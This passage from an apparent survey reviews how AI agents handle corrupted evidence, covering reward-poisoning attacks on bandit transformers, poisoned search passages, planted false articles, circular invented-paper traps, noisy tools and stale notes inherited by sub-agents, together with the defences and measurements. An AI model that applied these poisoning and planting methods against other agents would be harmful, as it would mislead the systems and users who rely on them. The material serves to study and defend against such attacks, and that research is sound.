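False evidence does the most damage when it stops the agent from gathering more, so a false reward that makes an arm look too good does less lasting harm. If the attacker had raised B's first reward to 1 instead, the agent would have chosen B, seen its true payoff of 0.6 and gone back to A after two rounds.

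### An attacker with a budget

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who changes rewards while the agent is in use. They adopt the ε-contamination model from robust statistics, in which the reward that the agent sees in round t is

r̃_t = the attacker's value, with probability ε; the true reward r̄_t, otherwise.

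The attacker sees the true reward, but the agent sees only r̃_t and doesn't know whether anyone has changed it. In the main experiments, the agent plays 500 rounds with five arms. The arms' average payoffs lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker picks an offset φ(i) for each arm i and adds it to that arm's reward in the rounds it controls. The two sides have opposed objectives:

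agent: maximise E[Σ r̄_t]

attacker: maximise −E[Σ r̄_t] − λ max(0, ‖φ‖ − B).

Both depend on the true rewards, even though the agent never knows which of the rewards it sees are true. The last term penalises the attacker when the overall size of its offsets, ‖φ‖, exceeds a budget B. (The full objective also penalises highly random attacks.)

With ε = 0.4 and B = 3, an attacker that uses its whole budget on the best arm lowers that arm's observed average by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, more than the range of true averages. An agent that relies on plain averages will therefore abandon the arm.

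Discarding extreme rewards gives limited protection against false ones. One classical defence removes the highest 40% and the lowest 40% of each arm's rewards before averaging. If the attacker has lowered 40% of the best arm's rewards, this removes all the false rewards but also the top two thirds of the true ones. The remaining rewards average about 0.33 too low, which is about twice the expected gap of 0.17 between the best two of five arms.

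### Training the agent against its attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues start with a decision-pretrained transformer and train it further on 200 bandit tasks, each with its own attacker. Every round of training has three steps:

1. The transformer plays 500 rounds of each task while the attacker corrupts some of the rewards. The agent's log records the corrupted rewards and the attacker's log records the true ones.
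2. Each attacker adjusts its offsets by reinforcement learning to reduce the agent's true reward.
3. The transformer learns to predict the best arm, which an oracle supplies, from the corrupted log.

The agent's losses rose sharply in the first few rounds as the attackers improved, then fell as it adapted to them. After 20 rounds, Sasnauskas and colleagues tested it against attackers from separate training runs.

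The table gives the regret, which is the true reward the agent lost by not always choosing the best arm. An agent that chose at random would have an expected regret of about 167. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms, and the robust versions are designed to withstand corrupted rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned both robust versions for better performance.

| Algorithm | Attacker trained against it | Random offsets | No attack |
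|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Standard decision-pretrained transformer | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB (trimmed averages) | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training cut the transformer's regret under attack by more than half, but made it perform slightly worse when there was no attack. Even the worst-hit algorithm did better than random choice, so on average its corrupted log was still more useful than no log, and there was no value inversion. The adversarially trained transformer's advantage was smaller when the attacker controlled fewer rounds. At ε = 0.1, attackers trained on that model left it with a regret of about 14, robust UCB with 19 and the standard transformer with 22.

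The adversarially trained transformer did worse against random offsets than against deliberate attacks. In a second kind of bandit, where each arm's payoff depends on known features, its regret was 2.5 under attack and 3.9 without one. The attacks may help the agent identify the best arm. If attackers usually lower that arm's rewards, a reward of −2 is a sign that the agent has found it. Sasnauskas and colleagues offer the related explanation that the model has learned which rewards are plausible for these tasks and can discount the rest. Under either explanation, part of the robustness comes from familiarity with a particular kind of attack.

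The results for adaptive attackers fit this interpretation. An adaptive attacker is itself a transformer that reads the agent's earlier choices and true rewards before picking each false one. Against it, the agent trained on fixed offsets had a regret of 88, about the same as Thompson sampling's 90 and robust UCB's 85. Training against adaptive attackers lowered the regret to 37. But the agent trained this way had a regret of 38 against fixed offsets and 21 with no attack, compared with 23 and 14 for the agent trained on fixed offsets.

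Results were also mixed on a small grid where the agent has to find the better of two goals. An attack aimed at the standard transformer cut its reward from 307 to 144, while the adversarially trained transformer earned 242 under an attack aimed at it. But with no attack, adversarial training lowered the reward from 307 to 267.

During training, the method depends on an oracle that knows the best action. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best action, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

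### When the better arm changes

Corruption leaves the arms as they were and falsifies what the agent sees. In a regime change, the rewards are true but the arms change, so the agent needs a different measure of success. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best single arm over the whole game. Dynamic regret compares it with the best arm in each round:

dynamic regret = Σ_t (r*_t − r_t),

where r*_t is the expected reward of the best arm in round t and r_t is that of the arm chosen. Recovery time is the number of rounds after a change before the agent again performs almost as well as an agent that knows the new rule.

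Suppose arm A gives 1 point with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2, and the probabilities swap after 50 of 100 rounds. Always choosing A yields an expected 40 + 10 = 50 points, and so does always choosing B. An agent that never switches from A therefore has zero ordinary regret, but its dynamic regret is 50 × 0.6 = 30.

An agent that averages all its past rewards would probably make the same mistake. After the swap, A's average sinks slowly towards 0.2. The agent's old estimate for B is also about 0.2 and stays there, because the agent has no reason to try B. To recover, the agent has to discount A's old successes and test its outdated estimate for B.

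A simple alternative is to switch arms after a fixed number of losses in a row.

| Losses in a row before switching | Average rounds before a false switch | Average rounds to notice the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 155 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 780 | 7.2 |

An agent that waits for three losses before switching loses about 4.8 × 0.6 = 2.9 points after the swap, far fewer than the 30 it would lose by never switching. As in the key-and-lock game, the best number of losses to wait for depends on how often changes happen.

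### A guarantee for transformers, with conditions

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can handle such changes about as well as any algorithm can. Over T rounds, its dynamic regret is at most on the order of

min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T },

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. J is one more than the number of changes, and Δ adds up their sizes. If the number of changes stays fixed while the game becomes 100 times as long, the bound grows only tenfold, so the average loss per round shrinks. If changes keep coming at a constant rate, J grows with T and the first term no longer guarantees any such improvement.

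The proof shows that a transformer can approximate Wei and Luo's 2021 algorithm, MASTER. MASTER runs copies of a basic bandit algorithm on windows of different lengths, which limits how much old data each copy uses. It also tests whether the rewards still match its predictions and restarts from an empty record if they don't. A transformer trained to imitate an algorithm without these safeguards also lacks them. Chen and colleagues note that LinUCB, a standard algorithm for bandits with features, can have dynamic regret proportional to T.

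The guarantee requires a good algorithm to imitate, a transformer large enough to copy it closely, and on the order of T³ log T training histories, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds that is about 7 billion histories, even if the unspecified constant is 1. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models typically meet the requirements on size and data. But most of their training text doesn't consist of bandit histories labelled with an expert's actions, so the theorem is weak evidence about language models.

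Their experiments used far less data, with 100,000 training samples for each setting. The transformers matched and sometimes beat LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the MASTER versions of both. In the harder test, a cosine wave multiplied the rewards, so the best and worst actions swapped every 20 to 28 rounds. The easier test raised all rewards during two periods of 50 rounds. If that preserved the order of the actions, the best action never changed and the agent had nothing to unlearn. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this type of bandit and few competing algorithms.

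### Language models when the rewards reverse

An early study of a language model found that it learned much more from good news than from bad. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose between pairs of slot machines. They described its behaviour with a standard model of learning, in which each reward r changes the estimated value V of a machine to

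V + α(r − V).

The best-fitting learning rate α was 0.87 when a reward was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. The machines' payoffs never changed in this study, but these rates suggest that an agent would be slow to abandon a machine whose payoffs fell. For example, an agent that values one machine at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and always picks the higher-valued one, would need 14 losses in a row to switch. A win after the first loss would raise its estimate for the first machine to 0.96.

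The asymmetry reversed for machines that Claude had not chosen but whose results it saw, and it disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had made the choice. These results come from one model, which is now several generations old.

Later tests with actual reversals gave varied results. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model built to imitate people in psychology experiments. The game was almost the same as the example above, with odds of 80% and 20% that swap after 50 rounds. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models typically responded more strongly than people to both positive and negative feedback in a card-sorting task whose rule changed without notice.

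The type of feedback may explain part of the difference. In the card-sorting task, the model is told whether each match was correct, so an error after a long run of successes is strong evidence of a new rule. In the bandit task, even the better arm loses 20% of the time, so a single loss is weaker evidence of a change. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) also found very fast recovery, with accuracy falling to almost zero at an unannounced switch and recovering after one error. However, the researchers selected these sessions because accuracy was high right after the first error, so the result doesn't show how often models recover this quickly.

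### Stress tests with stale context

An agent may recover slowly from a rule change because it has too little new evidence or because old evidence is misleading it. Run and Ding propose a test to distinguish these explanations. The experimenter records successful behaviour under the old rule, changes the rule, and gives the agent the same decision in four contexts: no log, new evidence only, new evidence plus the old record, and a log cut off exactly at the change. Their measure, stale-context sensitivity, is the agent's reward with only the new evidence minus its reward with both the new evidence and the old record. This is the same calculation as the accuracy drop in an insertion test, with reward in place of accuracy.

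In the two-armed game, suppose the new evidence is five plays of each arm after the swap, with one win for A and four for B. An agent that compares averages chooses B and scores 0.8 points per round on average. If the log also contains an old record of 45 plays of A with 36 wins and five plays of B with one win, the combined averages are 37/50 = 0.74 for A and 5/10 = 0.5 for B. The agent then chooses A and scores 0.2 on average, so its sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With no log, it would choose at random and score 0.5 on average, so the value inversion is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

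The old record should be persuasive, such as a demonstration that earned high rewards, because an agent can too easily ignore weak evidence. Run and Ding also recommend varying the length of the old record while holding the new evidence fixed. If recovery time grows with the length of the old record, the old evidence is outweighing the new.

An agent that used only its last few rewards would pass these tests. To detect such an agent, the experimenter can bring back the original rule after a period under the new one and check whether the agent recovers faster after this second change than after the first.

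According to Run and Ding, many current evaluations measure whether an agent can handle unfamiliar tasks or improves with a longer context. These tests don't show whether it can recover from a change, reject outdated demonstrations or reuse old evidence when a rule returns. An average over the whole game can also hide a collapse in performance just after the change. Many studies of language-model agents don't even include a comparison with an agent that has no memory. The survey proposes stress tests but reports no results from running them.

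### An attack or news

A surprising reward may mean that the log is wrong or that the agent's old beliefs are out of date. An agent that switches arms after three losses in a row takes about five rounds to respond when the arms really do swap payoffs. But if an attacker reports 40% of A's wins as losses, the agent will leave A after about 13 rounds on average, even though A is still the better arm. Waiting for four losses in a row extends this to 26 rounds but also delays the agent's response to real changes.

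Discarding extreme values has the opposite problem, as it did in regression. Suppose an agent has 100 rewards from an arm and the arm's payoff then drops sharply. If the agent trims the lowest 40% of its rewards, it will discard the first 66 rewards it receives after the drop.

If the attacker controls fewer than half the rounds, an agent can tell an attack from a real change by waiting for more rewards, because some true rewards still arrive during an attack, whereas a real change affects every later reward. If the attacker falsifies every reward from some point on, the attack looks exactly like a real change. The arms never changed in Sasnauskas and colleagues' study, and the rewards were never false in Chen and colleagues' study, so neither tested an agent that faced both possibilities.

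Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, built a game in which one of two buttons pays a point and a source reports the result of each press. After round 4 the reports may reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the source has started reporting the opposite of every result. Both explanations produce the same log, however long the game lasts. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent cannot do better than guessing in such cases without some assumption about the corruption or additional information about the source.

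Nik Khah supplied that information as a verified record of the actual reward from one round, alongside the reward the source had reported. If the two agree, the source is honest, because in this game a source that starts lying never stops. The models had to classify the source as honest or lying. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Honest source, nothing changed | Honest source, buttons swapped | Lying source |
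|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84 | 76 | 93–94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62 | 42 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74 | 52 | almost 100 |

All three models detected lies well but often accused honest sources of lying, most often when the buttons had really swapped. An agent with this tendency would resist false reports but would also dismiss true ones. Details that should not have mattered also affected the answers. The Qwen models' accuracy on honest sources fell by 24 to 35 points when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest".

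Nik Khah had decided in advance to discount results where a model scored below 90% even when the prompt stated the answer. Under a strict reading of this rule and a related one, the 42%, 52% and 74% in the table don't count. The clearest result is from Qwen2.5-72B, which was always right when the prompt gave the answer but called an honest source a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Reasoning first could help a model compare two numbers and draw a conclusion, so the error rates may be much lower for models that do so.

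## Tool-using agents given misleading observations

Nik Khah's models had a verified record to check the source's reports against. An agent that searches the web or calls a calculator rarely has one, because the tool is often its only source of facts. It can still compare results with each other or with its prior, or try a different query. How much these checks help depends on how much of the tools' output is bad.

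### The same agent with good, bad and no evidence

In the main experiment of *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues compared three conditions, in which an agent received faithful search results, misplaced paragraphs from other pages, or no evidence. The agent has eight steps to search, look for a term within a page and finish with an answer.

The researchers used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, and FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. In a smaller test, the agent used a calculator to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The HotpotQA scores are F1, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

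| Task and model | Faithful evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

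Every row shows a value inversion: the agent did worse with the misleading tool than with no evidence. GPT-4o gained 13.1 points from a faithful search tool and lost 49.9 from a misleading one. Suppose a tool works perfectly on some questions and misleads throughout on the rest. It is worth having only if the share of questions on which it works exceeds

(A_none − A_bad) / (A_clean − A_bad).

This is 49.9/63.0, or 79%, for GPT-4o and 17.6/40.1, or 44%, for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that can answer many questions unaided needs a more reliable tool to benefit from it.

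Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool that could return exactly the pages needed. The model's score with faithful evidence rose to 54.9, but its scores without evidence and with misplaced paragraphs hardly changed, so a weak search engine does not explain the inversion. Asking the model to write a short plan first didn't help either. It then scored 16.5 without evidence and 0.2 with misplaced paragraphs.

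The misplaced paragraphs are ordinary encyclopedia text, so most of them are probably true. They mislead because the tool presents them as the result of the agent's request. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 with passages that were on topic but wrong, still well below its 22.3 without evidence. The calculator test did use false results. The tool shifted whole-number answers by about 10% and gave the same wrong answer whenever the agent repeated a calculation.

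### Why the scores fell so far

Some of these agents may have failed to answer at all. GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 steps with misplaced paragraphs, so it must have used all eight steps on at least 81 of its 100 questions. An agent that keeps requesting a page it never receives can run out of steps before answering, which scores zero. The FEVER results also suggest missing answers. FEVER has three possible labels, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B was right only 3.1% of the time. It may have given no label, or answered that there was not enough information. The second answer would be reasonable given unrelated text, but it counts as wrong if the proper evidence supports or refutes the claim.

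The results depend heavily on what the prompt told the agents to do. Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt in every condition but did not publish its wording, so readers can't check whether it allowed an agent to answer from its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B evidently could do so, since it answered 73 of 300 questions correctly when asked directly, without the search loop, and 60 of 300 in the loop with no evidence. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.9 without evidence is suspiciously low, and the model may have kept searching when it could have answered.

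If the prompt told the agents to base their answers on the evidence, some of the harm from misleading evidence came from following that instruction. The comparison between conditions would still be fair, but the inversion might shrink if the prompt explained what to do when a tool seems broken. It also matters to users whether the agent gives a wrong answer or no answer, because a wrong answer is harder to notice.

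### One bad result or many

Early mistakes did less damage when the agent could correct them. When only its first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, which was 5.7 points lower than with faithful evidence throughout.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues corrupted only the first result and report that this caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B, which they call "concentrated anchoring". GPT-4o's performance fell much less after a single bad result but still collapsed when all the results were bad. The finding for Qwen2.5-7B is hard to reconcile with the 5.7-point loss, which is only 14% of the loss from persistent misplaced paragraphs. The two experiments used different measures of success and may have used different kinds of wrong text. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

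The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to predict failures from features of the agent's first step, such as the overlap between its query and the returned title. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model's AUC was 0.80. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A title that doesn't match the query is a sign of a faulty search, so the predictor may largely have been detecting corruption. When only the first search was bad, the AUC fell to 0.52.

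Qwen2.5-7B's runs failed more often when its first step contained more hedging words. The agent could express uncertainty about a result and still use it.

### Warnings and repeated queries

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple fixes with 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results corrupted. The first added a prompt warning that the tool might be unreliable. The second ran every search twice and accepted the result only if the two texts shared enough words. Otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results. The table gives the change in F1.

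| Repair | Model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Warning | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Repeated search | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Repeated search | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, the repeated search blocked every corrupted result but improved success only a little. Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent has another way to reach the answer. With 70% of results corrupted, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's success by 50 points on the 60 questions it could answer without evidence, and lowered it by about 5 points on the other 240. Llama-3.1-8B could answer almost none of the questions without evidence, which fits its losses. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative because other ways of dividing the questions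 gave weaker results.

The check also discarded good evidence, because it rejected a result if either of the two copies was corrupted. At 50% corruption, half of single searches were faithful, but both copies were faithful only a quarter of the time, and the check accepted 23% of results. At 70%, it accepted 8%, although 30% of single searches were faithful. A check that discarded fewer faithful results might have helped more. But repeating a query would never expose a source that always returns the same falsehood, as the altered calculator did.

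### Wrong guidance in an honest environment

An agent can sometimes discover that its instructions are bad by trying them. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, built a benchmark called MIRAGE to test this. It contains generated tasks in navigation, cooking and gaming, with guidance of varying accuracy and relevance. The kinds of guidance they consider include manuals, demonstrations, examples from memory and lessons from the agent's own earlier attempts. They also adapted tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, by adding noisy or incomplete instructions taken from demonstrations. They report serious failures in current agents.

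Suppose a cooking agent follows a recipe that lists the flour as being in the pantry, but the flour has moved to a cupboard. When the agent finds no flour in the pantry, it can infer that the recipe is wrong and search the rest of the kitchen. An agent that keeps returning to the pantry has failed to use evidence it already has. Incomplete guidance is harder to detect, because if the recipe leaves out a step, every instruction may work and the dish may still fail.

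In MIRAGE, only the guidance is unreliable, so a good agent should keep acting and observing. The misplaced paragraphs could not test whether an agent does this, because the best it could do with them was give up on the tool.

### One false article at the top of the results

A web search usually returns true and false pages together. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four small artificial internets, containing thousands of articles in total, and recorded which claims were true. Agents could search and open articles as often as they liked. In the attack condition, Shah and Ozgur put one false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search. The article contradicted the correct answer with detailed claims, such as invented statistics or studies. All the true articles were still available.

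Each model answered 587 questions ten times in each condition.

| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, false article first | Tool calls, ordinary search | Tool calls, false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never used the tools and scored close to zero in both conditions. Because they were barely exposed to the false article, their results don't show whether it would have misled them.

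The false article barely changed how much the agents searched. For GPT-4o, this is partly because it hardly investigated in either condition. Searching and opening an article are separate calls, so an average of 1.1 calls means that it usually answered from the titles and snippets of a single search. GPT-5 made more than six calls and still lost 47 points, which is harder to put down to a lack of effort. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), the decisive evidence also lies behind further investigation, and agents' accuracy in reasoning stayed below 43% in every condition. (That benchmark is also called MIRAGE but is unrelated to the one with cooking tasks.)

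The agents were also too confident. The average gap between GPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 30 to 64 percentage points. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, while its average confidence fell only from about 95% to 82%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. People did much better, with 98% correct in the ordinary condition and 93% with the false article, but they answered only a small sample of questions from one of the four artificial internets.

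Shah and Ozgur suggest that the agents treated a high rank as a sign of reliability. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never placed the same article lower in the results. A detailed article that directly addressed the question might have been just as persuasive in fifth place. They also didn't test a harmless article in first place, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the false claims.

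Like the FactConsolidation test, this one can't detect value inversion. Shah and Ozgur removed the questions that a strong model could answer without tools, so a model with no evidence would score close to zero.

### Poisoned results and invented papers

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of attack on tool-using agents. Their test software, Potemkin, intercepts what the tools return and alters it before the agent sees it. The altered text contains no instructions, so the attacks aren't prompt injections.

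In the first, an agent searched for evidence about a claim and judged whether it was true. Potemkin replaced one, three or five of the ten retrieved passages with text supporting the wrong verdict. Excluding runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict, the average rate of wrong verdicts across five models was 7.9% with no attack, 40.2% with one bad passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. A single bad passage was therefore enough to cause most of the increase. Passages written like neutral news reports misled the agents more often than formal ones with citations or informal ones that sounded like rumours.

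The second attack targeted how agents follow references. Agents wrote literature reviews using a database of real papers, to which Potemkin had added invented papers that cited one another in a circle. An agent entered the trap if it opened any of the invented papers. When asked for the most influential work on Adam, a method for training neural networks, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both recommended an invented survey. Qwen2.5-72B added that the survey had 450 citations.

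The table gives the rate of wrong verdicts with five bad passages and the share of runs that entered the trap. The first five models were tested in the main experiments and the last five in a later check with about 80 to 100 runs per attack.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
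| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama-3-70B avoided the trap mostly by not doing the task. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues sensibly recommend treating such a model as untested.

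Zhan and colleagues say the trap drives agents into infinite loops, but agents returned to invented papers two or more times in only 0.9% of runs. More often, they went around the loop once and stopped (30.6%) or accepted an invented paper without going around it at all (27.0%). The harm was wasted tool calls, typically about half of an agent's retrievals once it had entered the trap, and invented papers in the finished review.

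Another finding is based on very few cases. Zhan and colleagues report that agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident ("results prove"). The percentages for single models move in steps of about 7 points, which implies that each is based on around 15 claims and that the overall difference is about ten errors versus five.

### Does resisting one attack mean weakness to the other?

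The paper's abstract states that resistance to one of these attacks often increases vulnerability to the other, but the results don't support this. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong verdicts and entered the second-fewest traps, after Llama-3-70B, while Qwen2.5-72B did worst on both measures. Among the newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best on both. An inverse relationship would make the rank correlation between the two measures negative, but it is 0.8 in the older group and 0.5 in the newer one. Five models per group are too few to establish a positive relationship either.

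Zhan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which runs of one attack would succeed, then tested it on the other attack. They did this in both directions, and the AUCs were 0.55 and 0.58, close to guessing. They conclude that the two weaknesses are independent. But the features that predict a wrong verdict, such as cautious wording in a passage, have little to do with whether an agent opens a paper. A predictor built on them could fail to transfer even if the same models were vulnerable to both attacks.

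A model that does well against one attack may still do poorly against the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts of the ten models but entered 58% of the traps. Qwen3.5-397B gave about as many wrong verdicts as the average newer model but entered nearly every trap.

Two simple defences weakened both attacks but made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. One filtered out text to which a language model assigned low probability, and the other was an instruction to the agent to scrutinise what its tools returned. Each stopped the trap completely and cut the success rate of the poisoned passages from 41% to 22% or less. But with no attack under way, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83% to about 50%. Looser settings for the filter recovered some of the loss, and Zhan and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

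### How planted documents reach an agent

Potemkin gives the attacker direct control over tool results, which few real attackers have. An attacker can more easily plant a document in the collection that the agent searches. The search has to return that document for the question the attacker is targeting, and the document then has to mislead the model. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, its prompt or the software around it.

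The risk depends on who can add text to what an agent reads. Zhan and colleagues rate it highest for systems that accept contributions from users or let agents pick up tools from third parties. It is moderate for agents that search the open web, where an attacker has to compete for a high search ranking, and lower for agents confined to a fixed set of trusted services. Restricting who can write to a collection helps against planted documents but not against legitimate documents that have gone out of date.

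Poisoned memories work in much the same way, except that the agent itself may have stored the false text.

### Ordinary faults in tools

Tools also fail without an attacker. For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the problems they found in logs of people using agents. Tools failed to run, returned incomplete, wrong or misleading content, or buried the useful part in irrelevant text. Users contradicted themselves, left out details or changed the subject. The researchers then added such problems to existing benchmarks, requiring that each task remain solvable.

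The faults are of realistic kinds, but they are harsher than those that would occur by chance. A language model wrote them from instructions that the researchers had tuned to harm a strong agent such as o3 as much as possible. The results therefore reflect conditions somewhere between everyday errors and a deliberate attack.

The table shows success rates for five of the 24 models. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and each search task is a question that takes several documents to answer.

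| Model | τ²-Bench | With tool faults | With user problems | Search | With tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, reasoning | 87% | 56% | 78% | 49% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 81% | 61% | 72% | 49% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 73% | 57% | 65% | 35% | 29% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 50% | 29% | 27% |

Success fell by about a fifth on average across all models and tasks. Faults in tools did more harm than problems with users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a muddled user means but has no other way to learn what a broken tool would have returned.

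The most damaging fault was a tool that failed to run, which gives the agent no evidence. This is consistent with the value inversion that Zhang and colleagues found, because an agent without evidence can still answer a question from its prior, but a customer service agent also needs its tools to act. For example, it can't change a booking if it can't call the booking system. The average effect in AgentNoiseBench therefore combines the effects of misleading evidence and lost abilities, and the benchmark has no condition without evidence that would separate them.

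Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning before acting doesn't make agents more robust, because models invent explanations for the noise instead of discarding it. Their scores are less clear on this point. Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five lost a smaller share of their success to tool faults on τ²-Bench when they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without it. Reasoning showed no consistent benefit on the search tasks.

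Faults in the middle of a task also did more damage than faults at the beginning or end in all four model families the researchers compared. The researchers don't establish why. An agent that meets a fault early may have enough steps left to gather the evidence again, as Qwen2.5-7B did when only its first search went wrong. By the end, an agent may already have what it needs. Halfway through, it has begun to build on its results and has fewer steps left to replace a bad one.

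## Inherited conclusions and the effect of model capability

An agent that has built on a bad result may also pass it on, because some frameworks copy an agent's whole context to each sub-agent it starts, including conclusions the agent has since dropped. A more capable sub-agent may be no better at noticing that a conclusion is out of date, since a misleading search tool reduced GPT-4o's performance more than that of smaller models. To test the effect of capability, Hu and Ramachandran gave inherited notes to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

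### Three ways to hand over work

In every task, such as adding up grocery and restaurant spending, the sub-agent had enough raw evidence to find the answer without notes. Hu and Ramachandran compared three policies for what else it received:

- A fresh start provides only the raw evidence.
- A curated handoff adds the parent's correct conclusion.
- Full inheritance adds the correct conclusion and 1 to 32 copies of an obsolete one, which was true before the later purchases.

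Three differences in accuracy describe the results:

reuse benefit B = A_curated − A_fresh

stale penalty P = A_curated − A_full

net effect Δ = A_full − A_fresh = B − P.

The table gives the results with 32 obsolete copies, as percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, fresh start | B | P | Δ | Chose the obsolete answer, full inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
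| Qwen3-1.7B | 66 | 31 | 50 | −19 | 51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82 | 18 | 3 | +15 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85 | 15 | 2 | +13 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 20 | 0 | +20 | 0 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the correct note raised the score by 31 points and the obsolete copies lowered it by 50, so the model scored 19 points lower with full inheritance than with a fresh start. For Qwen3-4B, the note added 18 points and the copies removed 3, a net gain of 15. The neutral-filler control rules out length as the cause of the smaller model's loss.

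Hu and Ramachandran call the range of capability in which full inheritance does net harm a "danger band", because the 1.7B model did worse than both its smaller and its larger neighbours. Obsolete notes also harmed the smallest model, but a 30-point gain from the correct note offset the 30-point loss, leaving a net effect of zero. On easier counting tasks, where it scored 74–83% from a fresh start and so had more accuracy to lose than at the default difficulty, full inheritance lowered its score by 6 to 13 points.

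### Resistance that depends on a second note

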